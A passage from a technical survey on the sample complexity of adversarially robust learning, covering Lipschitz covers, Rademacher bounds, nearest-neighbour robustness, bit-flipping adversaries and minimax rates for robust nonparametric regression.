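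Von Luxburg and Bousquet use a general form of this result for functions with L = 1 on bounded, connected spaces in which every subset of diameter 2t fits in a ball of radius t. The base-2 logarithm of N(a) is at least the covering number of the space at radius 2a, and at most the covering number at radius a/2 plus a small term. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) states the result in terms of metric entropy, the logarithm of a covering number. The metric entropy of the Lipschitz functions is exponentially larger than that of the space they are defined on.

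### Perturbations do not enlarge the cover

Without an adversary, f classifies x correctly when y·f(x) is positive. With an adversary, what matters is the smallest value over the ball:

m_f(x, y) = min of y·f(x′) over all x′ within r′ of x.

This worst-case margin is positive exactly when f gives the right label under every allowed perturbation. A cover of the class of functions f also covers the class of functions m_f, even though each value of m_f depends on a whole ball of inputs.

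Suppose that f and g differ by at most a everywhere, and let x′ be the point in the ball where y·g is smallest. Then

m_f(x, y) ≤ y·f(x′) ≤ y·g(x′) + a = m_g(x, y) + a.

Swapping f and g gives the reverse inequality, so m_f and m_g differ by at most a. Replacing each g in a cover with m_g therefore gives a cover of the worst-case margins with the same accuracy and no more members. The same argument, with a maximum instead of the minimum, shows that the worst-case losses of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between their ordinary losses. The proof does not depend on the norm or the radius.

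The proof requires f and g to be close at every point. A cover that is accurate only on average can be much smaller. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) approximates every 1-Lipschitz function of Gaussian inputs by a polynomial whose degree depends only on the accuracy, so for a fixed accuracy the number of coefficients grows only polynomially with d. But two functions that are close on average can still differ at rare points, and an adversary may be able to move an input to one of them. A cover of neural networks that is accurate only at the training inputs has a similar weakness. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) instead uses a uniform cover of the ordinary class to bound, layer by layer, the cover of a network's worst-case losses.

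For separated data, the cover gives a learner directly. The distance classifier has a score of size at least 1 at every input and Lipschitz constant at most 1/r, so within r′ of an input the score keeps the right sign and a size of at least 1 − r′/r. Dividing it by 1 − r′/r and cutting it off at ±1 gives a function f with worst-case margin 1 at every input and Lipschitz constant at most

L = 1/(r − r′).

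Take a cover with accuracy a < 1. Some g in it is within a of f, so its worst-case margin is at least 1 − a and its robust error is zero. The learner doesn't know which member this is, but it can choose any member that makes no robust error on the training data. A member with robust error above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). The chance that any such member passes is at most N(a) · e^(−εn), which is no more than δ once

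n ≥ (ln N(a) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is about 1.1 · L^d/ε examples when a is close to 1. No computer could search such a list, but sample complexity measures only the number of examples needed.

### Rademacher complexity and the rate L/n^(1/d)

With noisy labels, there may be no function with zero robust error. A learner can still pick the function with the lowest training loss, provided that training loss and expected loss on fresh inputs are close for every function in the class at once. The difference between the two losses is the generalization gap.

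A suitable loss for robust learning is 1 when the worst-case margin is 0 or less, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Its average is always at least the robust error. The loss changes no faster than the margin, so if two functions differ by at most *a* everywhere, their losses also differ by at most *a*.

*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) bounds a robust gap with a single cover. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n independent values strays from its expectation, controls the gap for each member, and every other function is close to some member. Applied to the Lipschitz class, this gives a gap of order

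a + √(ln N(a) / n).

A very fine cover does not help, because ln N(a) grows like (L/a)^d as the scale a shrinks. The best scale gives a gap that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)) for fixed L.

A sharper bound uses the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit coin tosses. Attach a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each training input xᵢ. The Rademacher complexity is

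R = E[ max over f of (1/n) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ],

where E is the average over the signs. A class with only one function has R = 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the sample has R = 1. Wu and colleagues use the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

expected loss − training loss ≤ 2R + b · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n),

where b is the largest possible loss and R is the complexity of the losses, averaged over samples.

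Covering numbers bound R through a method called chaining, which approximates each function by a coarse cover first and then by finer and finer ones. A coarse cover has few members, and each refinement changes the function only slightly, so the total is smaller than with one fine cover. In the version that von Luxburg and Bousquet prove, for any ε > 0,

R ≤ 2ε + (4√2/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du,

where the integral starts at ε/4. Starting at zero would make it infinite, because √(ln N(u)) grows like (L/u)^(d/2). For d ≥ 3 the small values of u dominate, and the integral is of order L^(d/2) · ε^(1 − d/2). Setting ε = L/n^(1/d) makes both terms of order L/n^(1/d).

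This is also the distance argument in another form. In a cube with n evenly spread points, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by about L/n^(1/d) between them. Von Luxburg and Bousquet make the connection exact for two samples of n points. The largest difference between the averages of a 1-Lipschitz function on the two samples equals the smallest average distance between partners when each point in one sample is paired with a point in the other. For d ≥ 3 this distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so a better proof could not improve the rate.

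Perturbations do not enlarge the cover, so the same bound holds for clean and robust loss. The radius r′ affects the bound only through L, because a function with a large worst-case margin at a larger radius may have to be steeper. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) also finds that the sample sizes for adversarial training with a worst-case surrogate loss match those without an adversary up to constants.

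### How far apart the bounds are

With no adversary, the upper and lower bounds differ by about a factor of two. If the classes are strictly more than 2r apart, the largest grid of independently labelled points has K = ⌈1/(2r)⌉^d points, which for r = 0.1 is 5^d instead of the earlier 6^d. The nearest-neighbour proof with r′ = 0 uses the same number of cells. Reaching a clean error of ε takes at least about K/(2eε) examples in the worst case, and K/(eε) are enough. The gap remains because the upper bound counts every empty cell as an error, while a guess there would be right half the time.

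For d = 10, r = 0.1 and an error of 1%, the bounds are as follows.

| Bound | Radius r′ of the adversary | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by any learner | 0 | about 180 million |
| Enough for nearest neighbours | 0 | 361 million |
| Enough for nearest neighbours | 0.05 | 370 billion |
| Enough for the search through a Lipschitz cover | 0.05 | about 1.8 quadrillion |
| Enough for nearest neighbours | 0.09 | 3.6 quintillion |

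With an adversary, the base raised to the power d is about 1/(2r) in the lower bound and 1/(2(r − r′)) in the upper bound. At r′ = r/2 the bounds differ by a factor of two per coordinate, or 1,024 for d = 10. The constants in the chaining bound are much worse. For the unit ball, its leading term is 96L/n^(1/d), which falls below 1, the largest value R can take, only when n exceeds (96L)^d. With L = 10 and d = 10, that is about 7 × 10^29 examples. Wu and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching, and both are exponential in d, but (96L)^d is larger than the packing bound's (L/2)^d by a factor of 192 per coordinate.

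Because of the gap between the two bounds, it is unclear how much of the upper bound is due to the robustness requirement. The packing argument measures only clean error, so it does not account for examples that a learner needs solely because of the adversary. Nearest neighbours does need closer training examples when r′ is larger. If a positive test input lies at 0 on a line, with its closest positive training example at −s and a negative one just beyond 2r, the rule changes its answer near r − s/2. The adversary therefore succeeds whenever s is clearly larger than 2(r − r′). But a learner that uses its knowledge of r might place the boundary better, and the two bounds do not settle whether every learner needs more examples as r′ approaches r.

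### Nearest neighbours in the limit of infinite data

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri study the same slack between r and r′ but do not bound the number of examples needed. They call a learner r-consistent if, for every γ > 0 and ε > 0, its robust error at radius r − γ comes within ε of the best possible robust error at radius r, given enough examples. For nearest neighbours on separated data in a cube, the cell argument gives a bound on the sample size, using ⌈1/(2γ)⌉^d cells.

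The theorem also covers rules that take a weighted vote among the training examples. On separated data, it applies if examples beyond any fixed distance lose all their weight as the sample size n grows, even at the worst point the adversary can reach. Voting among the k nearest neighbours meets this condition whenever k/n goes to zero. Kernel rules, which weight each example by a function of its distance, meet it if the weight falls fast enough. In a counterexample, 10% of the data sits at −1 with a negative label and 90% at +1 with a positive one, and the weight stops falling beyond a short distance. At −0.7, all examples have equal weight, so the positive majority wins the vote, and an adversary with radius 0.3 can make the rule misclassify every negative input.

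*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) shows that if k is fixed and both labels can occur at the same place, the distance from a test input to the nearest change of label shrinks to zero as the sample grows, although the clean error may stay low. This happens because more data puts small groups of wrongly labelled neighbours ever closer to the test input. The rule becomes as robust as the classifier with the lowest clean error if k grows at least like √(d · n · log n). Ignoring the constant, that is about 12,000 neighbours for a million examples in ten dimensions, which Wang and colleagues consider too many for practical use.

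k can be much smaller if the guaranteed region around each input adapts to the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the fixed ball with the set of points closer to the input than to any point where the other label is at least as likely. k must then grow faster than log n, because the vote has to be right across the whole region, not only at the input.

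As the alternating-label example showed, the classifier with the lowest clean error may be a poor target. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore analyse adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest training examples needed to leave examples with opposite labels more than 2r apart. Nearest neighbours trained on the remaining examples are r-consistent for every distribution. In their test on two noisy, interlocking half-moons in the plane, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.09, this method's robust accuracy levelled off at about 80%, against 70% for a histogram rule trained on the same pruned data.

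## How the perturbation radius and smoothness change the bound

The packing bound falls as the perturbation radius r grows, even though a larger r means a stronger adversary. In the cube [0,1]^d with ℓ∞ distance, the bound is half the number of points that fit at least 2r apart, and fewer points fit as r grows. The numbers for ten coordinates are as follows.

| Radius r | Points at least 2r apart | Examples that do not suffice |
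|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 25.9 billion | about 13 billion |
| 0.1 | 60,466,176 | 30,233,088 |
| 0.2 | 59,049 | 29,524 |
| 0.3 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the radius r from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the bound by a factor of about a thousand. This does not mean that stronger adversaries are easier to resist, because r stands for two quantities here. Increasing one raises the sample complexity, and increasing the other lowers it.

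### The gap and the reach

In the packing argument, r is half the gap between the classes, and a wider gap helps the learner because each labelled example determines the labels in a larger region. The adversary's reach is a separate quantity, written r′ in the previous section. Increasing r′ on fixed data enlarges the ball around every input. Any ball that contained a misclassified point still contains it, so the robust error of a classifier cannot fall, and a learner with a fixed error target needs at least as many examples as before.

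In the earlier example on the line, positives lie on [0, 0.25] and negatives on [0.5, 1], so the gap between the classes is 0.25 however far the adversary can move an input. If the adversary can move an input by 0.05, every boundary between 0.30 and 0.45 is safe. If it can move it by 0.12, only boundaries between 0.37 and 0.38 are safe, a window fifteen times narrower. A learner that puts the boundary halfway between its rightmost positive example and its leftmost negative one then needs those two examples to lie about fifteen times closer to the edges of their classes, which takes about fifteen times as many examples.

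The effect is much larger in ten dimensions. With r = 0.1, raising r′ from 0 to 0.09 multiplies the number of examples that suffice for nearest neighbours by ten billion.

Theorems often use r for both the gap between classes and the adversary's reach, by assuming r-separated data and an adversary of radius r. Raising r then increases both, but the packing bound, which counts only clean errors, depends only on the gap. In a real photograph dataset, the images determine the gap. A researcher who tests a classifier at a larger attack radius changes only the reach, so the table gives no reason to expect learning to become easier.

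### Where the exponential stops

The bound ends abruptly in the last rows of the table. The cube's 2^d corners are all exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so they all remain in the packing until 2r exceeds 1. Beyond that, no two points of the cube are far enough apart to belong to different classes, so all the data must have the same label. For images, an adversary with r = 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 is far below this.

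In the ℓ2 unit ball, the bound stops being exponential in d when the spacing 2r exceeds √2, which means r exceeds about 0.71. Kuperberg (2001) proved that the ball can hold at most d + 1 points if every pair is more than √2 apart. Rankin had proved this in 1955 for points on the surface of the ball.

A short proof uses the inner product x · y, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The squared distance between x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x · y. Both lengths are at most 1, so a distance above √2 forces x · y to be negative. Now pick one of the points, z, and remove from every other point its component along z. This changes x · y to

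x · y − (x · z)(y · z) / |z|².

Both factors in the numerator are negative, so their product is positive and the new inner product is still negative. This step removes one point and one dimension. Repeating it until we reach a line leaves at most two points, because no three numbers can have pairwise negative products. The original set therefore had at most d + 1 points.

At slightly larger spacings, the maximum number of points has an upper limit that doesn't depend on d. Cox, King and colleagues (2020), in *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*, state Rankin's bound that among M points on the unit sphere, some pair has an inner product of at least −1/(M − 1). That pair's squared distance is therefore at most 2M/(M − 1). If all points are at least 1.5 apart, 2M/(M − 1) must be at least 2.25, so M ≤ 9 in any number of dimensions. At a spacing of exactly √2, 2d points fit,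 such as the two points where each axis meets the sphere.

Below √2, exponentially many points fit. Take vectors whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with a coin toss for each sign. Every such vector has length 1. Two of them differ in about half their coordinates, and each differing coordinate adds 4/d to the squared distance, so that distance is usually close to √2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that two of them are closer than s is at most e^(−d(2 − s²)²/8). A set of M vectors has fewer than M²/2 pairs, so for some outcome of the coin tosses,

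M = e^(d(2 − s²)²/16)

vectors are all at least s apart (rounding M down). For any fixed s below √2, this grows exponentially with d.

The number of points can grow very slowly with dimension. For s = 1 the construction gives e^(d/16) points, but for s = 1.4 it gives only e^(d/10,000), which is still below 2 at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image. An upper bound in *On Order and Rank of Graphs* (2012) also grows slowly near the threshold. It allows fewer than (d² − 1) · (√2/s)^d points with spacing s on the sphere, which for d = 100 is about 10^19 when s = 1 and about 27,000 when s = 1.4.

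The case s = 1, or r = 1/2, is the kissing problem, which asks how many unit balls can touch a central unit ball without overlapping. Seen from the centre, the touching balls are at least 60 degrees apart, which is a distance of 1 on the unit sphere. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018) proves that the maximum number grows at least like d^(3/2) · (2/√3)^d, where 2/√3 is about 1.15. Comparing volumes gives an upper bound of about 2^d. Later work has narrowed the range, but according to *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2021), the best known upper and lower bounds are still exponentially far apart.

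In the ℓ2 ball, learning is easy beyond the threshold, but this needs a separate proof because the packing argument gives only a lower bound. If every positive input x is more than √2 from every negative input y, then x · y is always negative. Suppose a weighted average of positive inputs coincided with a weighted average of negative inputs at z. Then z · z would be a weighted average of the negative products x · y, which is impossible because a squared length cannot be negative. Since no such averages coincide, every finite sample has a flat boundary that separates the two classes. Flat boundaries in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, the same number as in Kuperberg's theorem. A learner that picks any flat boundary consistent with its examples therefore reaches a clean error of ε with a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε.

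Image data lie in the cube [0,1]^d, which fits in an ℓ2 ball of radius √d/2 rather than the unit ball, so the threshold for the spacing grows to √(d/2). For CIFAR-10, the exponential disappears only when r exceeds 19.6, while the common ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. At realistic radii, the gap between the classes is far too small to remove the exponential in either norm.

### Flipping bits

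To isolate the effect of the adversary's reach, we need to keep the data fixed while the adversary grows stronger. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied strings of d bits. The adversary may flip up to r bits of a test string, so r now measures only the adversary's reach. All strings are equally likely, and there is no gap between the classes.

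The functions to learn are monotone conjunctions, among the simplest in learning theory. A monotone conjunction selects some of the d input bits and outputs 1 if all the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Without an adversary, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. The learner starts with the conjunction of all d bits and deletes any bit that is 0 in an example labeled 1, because that bit cannot be in the target.

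The number of samples needed to learn against an adversary depends on what counts as an error. Let c be the true function, h the learner's classifier and x the test string. Gourdeau and colleagues count an error at x if h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ that the adversary can reach. They call the probability of such an error the "exact-in-the-ball" risk. The usual robust error instead compares h(x′) with c(x), the true label of the original string, so it requires h to give the same label to every string the adversary can reach.

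The two measures agree if the true function is constant on every ball around the data, and they can differ widely if it is not. For example, if the true function is a conjunction of three bits, it outputs 1 only on 111. An adversary who can flip one bit can change its output on that string and on the three strings with exactly two 1s. The true function's robust error under the usual measure is therefore 50%, while a classifier that always outputs 0 has an error of 12.5%. Under the exact measure, the true function always has zero error.

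*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses photographs and handwritten digits to show when each measure is appropriate. A small change to a photograph will not turn a boat into a dog, so the label should stay the same. A few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, so a good classifier should change its answer.

### Samples exponential in the number of flips

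Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that learning monotone conjunctions under the exact measure takes at least 2^(κr) examples for any κ below 2, once d and r are large enough. The lower bound is therefore close to 4^r.

The proof uses two conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, of 2r bits each, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each one with probability 4^(−r), so both equal 0 on all n random examples with probability (1 − 4^(−r))^(2n). This probability is at least 1/2 as long as n is below about 0.35 · 4^r, or about 363,000 examples for r = 10. When both conjunctions equal 0 on every example, all the labels are 0 and the learner cannot tell which conjunction produced them.

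At least half of all strings have r or more ones among the 2r bits of c₂. For these strings, the adversary can make c₂ equal 1 by flipping the remaining zeros, which takes at most r flips. These flips do not change the bits of c₁, so c₁ is almost always still 0. The two functions therefore disagree somewhere in the ball for at least close to half of all strings. At a point of disagreement, any classifier h is wrong about one of them, so the errors of h with respect to c₁ and c₂ add up to at least 5/12. If a fair coin chooses the target, the average error given an uninformative sample is at least 5/24. Such samples occur at least half the time, so the expected error is at least 5/48, or about 10%.

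The bound also applies to linear classifiers on bit strings and to decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules, because both classes include these conjunctions. The bound is much stronger than an earlier exponential one by Diochnos and others, which Gourdeau and colleagues describe as informative only when the adversary can flip at least about √d bits.

If r = log₂ d, then 4^r = d², so the lower bound is only polynomial in d. The 2019 paper proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough when r grows no faster than log d, and is not enough when r grows faster. The positive result considers two cases. If the target's length is of order log d, a polynomial sample contains many strings labelled 1, and the deletion algorithm recovers the target exactly. The resulting classifier is right on every string, so an adversary cannot cause errors. If the target is much longer than both log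 d and r, an adversary with r flips can almost never satisfy it, so always answering 0 is nearly always right throughout the ball.

This result also covers distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α. The 2022 paper extends it to decision lists whose rules test at most k bits each, for any fixed k. The bound is polynomial, but for k = 2 and uniformly distributed strings, its degree in 1/ε is on the order of 16,000. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could do better.

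The lower bound depends on the definition of robust error. In the hard case, the true conjunction has 2r bits and is 1 on one string in 4^r. A classifier that always answers 0 needs no data, and its usual robust error is 4^(−r). So the result does not prove that an adversary makes the usual robust learning problem need more samples. The learner needs exponentially many samples because it has to predict how the true label changes in regions that random examples almost never reach.

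For the same reason, a learner generally cannot guarantee low exact error without assumptions on the distribution. Suppose the first two bits of every string are always equal. The functions "answer the first bit" and "answer the second bit" then agree on every example, but flipping one of those bits makes them differ. Even with unlimited data, the learner's exact error is at least 50% for one of the two functions. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if even one bit can be flipped, the only classes learnable for every distribution are trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two functions that disagree on every input.

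Gourdeau also asked whether better access to the true function would help. Letting the learner request labels for strings near its training examples does not remove the exponential sample requirement for conjunctions. A more powerful query lets the learner propose a classifier and receive either confirmation that it is correct everywhere within a given distance of a training example, or a counterexample. If that distance equals the adversary's reach, robust learning becomes possible for any distribution, though the number of samples and queries needed depends on the class. If the distance is smaller, robust learning without assumptions on the distribution remains impossible for many classes.

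### Smoother functions

A Lipschitz function can still have sharp corners, like the tips of the cones in the packing argument. We might hope that a learner could use fewer examples if it knew the function was smoother. The standard scale for this is Hölder smoothness, written β. For β up to 1, it means that for some constant C,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · dist(x, x′)^β for every pair of inputs.

With β = 1, the inequality is the Lipschitz condition. With β = 1/2, the function may be as steep as √x is near zero. For β above 1, let k be the largest integer below β. The function must have bounded derivatives up to order k, and those of order k must satisfy the inequality with exponent β − k. For example, β = 2 means the first derivatives are Lipschitz.

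The results for attacks on smooth functions concern regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Each training label is f(x) plus random noise, and the inputs spread over the whole cube [0,1]^d without large gaps or concentrations. The learner returns an estimate g, and its error under attack is the average over x of the largest value of

(g(x′) − f(x))², where x′ lies within r of x.

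The minimax error is the smallest error that any learner can guarantee for every function of smoothness β. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, proved that, up to constant factors, it equals

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Peng and Yang had previously found a similar sum for the largest error over all inputs, in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2025). That paper also gave an upper bound for the average squared error, with an extra logarithmic factor, but left open whether that bound was optimal. The later paper removes the logarithmic factor and proves a matching lower bound.

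The second term is the usual error without an adversary. To estimate f at a point, a learner can average the labels in a box of side h around it. For β up to 1, the values of f in the box differ by about h^β, which adds about h^(2β) to the squared error. The box holds about n · h^d examples, so label noise adds about 1/(n · h^d). Enlarging the box increases the first error and reduces the second. They balance at h = n^(−1/(2β + d)), where each is n^(−2β/(2β + d)). For smoother functions, the learner fits a polynomial in each box instead of an average, and the same calculation applies.

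The first term comes from the movement of the input, and more data cannot remove it. Suppose the learner is given the function f(x) = x on the real line. It receives x′, and the original input could be anywhere from x′ − r to x′ + r. The true value could therefore be x′ − r or x′ + r, so any number the learner returns can be off by at least r, giving a squared error of at least r². In general, Peng and Yang show that when f is known, the smallest possible worst-case error is half the largest range of values that f takes within the adversary's reach. A function of smoothness β ≤ 1 can vary by about r^β over a distance r. Smoothness beyond β = 1 doesn't reduce this below order r, because even an infinitely smooth function such as f(x) = x changes by r over that distance.

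Here r is the greatest ℓ2 distance the adversary can move an input, so in high dimensions the first term can be much larger than it would be if r were the ℓ∞ radius.

### The critical radius

For small r, the second term dominates and the attack does not change the rate. The two terms are equal at a critical radius of n^(−1/(2β + d)) for β ≤ 1 and n^(−β/(2β + d)) for β > 1. The table gives this radius for d = 10 and a million examples, along with the number of examples needed to reduce the second term to 0.01. Both columns ignore constant factors.

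| Smoothness β | Examples for a second term of 0.01 | Critical radius at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^22 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10^12 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10^7 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10^4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10^3 | 0.01 |

A learner needs a trillion examples when β = 1 but only a thousand when β = 10. The total error also includes the first term, which is 0.01 when r = 0.1 and β is at least 1, so the total cannot fall below 0.01 however many examples the learner has.

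As the smoothness β increases, the critical radius rises slightly until β = 1 and then falls. Beyond β = 1, more smoothness makes estimation more accurate, but the damage from an attack stays at r², so weaker attacks become noticeable.

The packing argument explains the second column. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.1. Suppose f is made of separate bumps of height 0.1, each pointing up or down according to a coin toss. A bump of this height and smoothness β can be as narrow as about 0.1^(1/β), so about 10^(d/β) of them fit in the cube. The learner needs about 100 noisy examples per bump to tell its direction, because averaging 100 labels reduces noise of size 1 to 0.1. The total is 100 · 10^(d/β), which for d = 10 is 10^12 when β = 1 and 10^3 when β = 10.

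The exponent is d/β, so greater smoothness β reduces the effective dimension, but the number of examples still grows exponentially with d for any fixed β. For d = 3,072 and β = 10, the formula gives about 10^309 examples. Reducing that to a thousand would require β = 3,072.

### Learners that reach the rate

To reach these rates, an estimate must be accurate everywhere in the ball around a typical input, and low clean error does not guarantee this. Peng and Yang give the example of f = 0 on the segment from 0 to 1, with an estimate that is right everywhere except at about e^n evenly spaced points. These points have total length zero, so the clean error is zero. But an adversary who can move an input by e^(−n) can always reach one of them, so the error under attack never shrinks. Their proof bounds the error under attack by twice the worst squared estimation error in the ball plus twice the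 largest squared change of f within it.

The optimal learner divides the cube into boxes and, in each box, fits a polynomial to nearby examples. The side of a box is about n^(−1/(2β + d)), as it would be without an adversary, or about r if r is larger. Fitting detail finer than r would not help, because the adversary can move an input that far. A second version, which can be run without knowing β or r, comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate.

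The earlier paper uses a simpler correction that works with any ordinary estimate. For each input, the learner finds the largest and smallest values of its estimate within the adversary's reach and returns their midpoint. In a simulation with 200 examples of a cone-shaped function of two variables, this lowered the error under attack from 0.0273 to 0.0221. A ridge penalty, which discourages steep slopes in each local fit, lowered it only to 0.0271. Peng and Yang say this is because the penalty limits the slope of each fit but not the differences between fits at neighbouring points.

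The direction of an attack can also matter. If f has smoothness 1 along one coordinate and 1/2 along another, moving an input by 0.01 can change f by about 0.01 in the first direction but by about 0.1 in the second. All these rates are for the best possible learner. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) derives separate minimax rates in the same Hölder setting for learners that fit every noisy label exactly.

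### What the constants hide

The figure of a thousand examples for β = 10 is too low. The optimal learner then needs polynomials of degree 9, and a thousand examples cannot determine the 92,378 coefficients of even one such polynomial in ten variables. The rate describes how the error shrinks as n grows with d fixed, and its constant factors may depend on d in any way. In the earlier paper, for instance, Peng and Yang allow the constant in front of the radius term to be as large as a multiple of d^(k/2), which is about 32,000 for d = 10 and k = 9.

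Results on noiseless approximation confirm that the dependence on d can be severe. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) reports a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski that, even for infinitely smooth functions, a method needs at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ exact function values to guarantee any error below 1 at every point. This lower bound is only 32 values for d = 10 but about 10^462 for a CIFAR-10 image. Judged by the rate formula alone, dimension would hardly matter for such functions, because n^(−2β/(2β + d)) approaches 1/n as β grows.

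*Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) proves that the number of function values needed grows faster than exponentially with d if every partial derivative up to some fixed order is at most 1. For first derivatives, a volume comparison shows why. Such a function can be zero at every sampled point and rise between them as fast as the distance from the nearest one, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate changes. To keep the error below t, every point of the cube must therefore lie within t of a sampled point. A ball of radius t in this distance has volume (2t)^d/d!, so at least d!/(2t)^d samples are necessary. For t = 0.5 and d = 10, this is 10!, or about 3.6 million.

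These theorems concern the largest error over the whole cube, a stricter measure than the average error under attack, so they do not directly set the constants in Peng and Yang's formula. But they show that it is unsafe to infer sample sizes from the exponent. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) concludes that classical smoothness assumptions usually do not make high-dimensional approximation feasible. It also rejects the claim that smoothness never helps, citing a class of infinitely smooth functions, studied by Vybíral, for which the amount of information needed grows more slowly than exponentially.

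### Smoothness and robust classification

For separated classes, requiring smoothness alone does not change the lower bound. We can round off the tip and base of each cone in the packing argument to get an infinitely smooth bump of the same height and radius. Every labelling of the packed points then has an infinitely smooth score with the right sign everywhere in the ball around each point.

Only a limit on the size of the derivatives can exclude these bumps. A bump that falls from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.1 and is flat at both ends needs second derivatives of about 400. If the second derivatives of the score are known to be below 100, each bump needs a radius of at least 0.2, so fewer independent labels fit in the cube. In general, the limit on second derivatives must be four times smaller to halve the number of positions along each axis. The 2r separation between classes does not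 imply any such limit, so a learner would need separate evidence for it.

When the classes are separated, the robust classification error can reach zero, whereas robust regression keeps some error however much data the learner has. An adversary can change the distance classifier's score at every input, so a learner that had to predict the score would always have some error. A classifier only has to get the sign of the score right, and no perturbation smaller than r can change that sign.

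## When accurate learning is easy and robust learning is exponential

The packing bound cannot show how many extra samples robustness requires, because the problems it uses are just as hard without an adversary. A similar bound on network size has the same limitation. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that if we know only that two classes are 2r apart, a neural network may need a number of parameters exponential in d just to classify clean inputs correctly. They note that in practice, ordinary networks often reach high clean accuracy.

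To isolate how many extra examples robustness requires, we need a problem where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but no learner can find the robust one from a reasonable number of examples. Prach and Lampert built such a problem from the corners of a cube.

### A cube with one revealing coordinate

Each input has d coordinates. A fair coin toss sets each of the first d − 1 to +1 or −1, and together these signs form a pattern s. An arbitrary function φ maps each pattern to +1 or −1. The last coordinate is δ · φ(s), where δ is a small positive number such as 0.01. The input's label is φ(s), which is also the sign of the last coordinate.

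For example, let d = 3 and δ = 0.01, and let φ multiply the two signs. The possible inputs are (1, 1, 0.01), (1, −1, −0.01), (−1, 1, −0.01) and (−1, −1, 0.01). This φ is one of 16 possible functions. In general there are 2^(d−1) sign patterns and 2^(2^(d−1)) functions, so d = 10 gives about 10^154 functions.

For every φ, some classifier has zero robust error at any radius below 1. It applies φ to the signs of the first d − 1 coordinates and ignores the last coordinate. A perturbation with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that started at 1 or −1, so the signs still equal the original values.

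An accurate classifier is also easy to learn. The sign of the last coordinate is always the right label, so a learner with this rule built in needs no data, and one that has to find the rule needs very little. Suppose d = 27 and the learner chooses among 54 rules, each of which returns the sign of one coordinate or the opposite sign. If φ is random, each of the 52 rules based on the other 26 coordinates agrees with 20 different examples with probability 2^(−20). The chance that any of them agrees with all 20 is about 1 in 20,000.

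The robust classifier is much harder to find. An adversary with radius δ can set the last coordinate to zero, which leaves only the pattern s. If coin tosses decide φ, the packing argument applies to the patterns. The learner can only guess the label of a pattern it has not seen, and a fresh input has a pattern it has seen with probability at most n/2^(d−1). The average robust error is therefore at least

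½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

To keep the average robust error above 49%, Prach and Lampert set d to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. For n = 1,000,000, this gives d = 27 and about 67 million patterns, and any learner has an average robust error of at least 49.2%. Always answering "+1" gives about 50%, so a million examples reduce the error by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

Setting the last coordinate to zero works against all of the classifiers, so the adversary does not need to know which one it faces or search for a weak point. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it would add copies of the training examples with the last coordinate altered, and these copies contain no new patterns.

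As on the packing grid, the best strategy is to memorise and guess. For d = 27, δ = 0.01 and an ℓ∞ adversary, the sample sizes for an average robust error of 1% are as follows.

| Adversary's reach r′ | Examples |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20 are more than enough |
| From 0.01 to just below 1 | about 263 million are necessary |
| 1 or more | no number is enough |

The gap between the classes is the same in every row, so the whole increase comes from the adversary's reach. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, for a fixed class of classifiers, robustness raises the worst-case sample complexity by at most a constant factor. The increase here is consistent with their result because, on the cube, the accurate rule is linear but the robust rule comes from the far larger class of all functions of the signs.

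### Why a small Lipschitz constant rules out the easy answer

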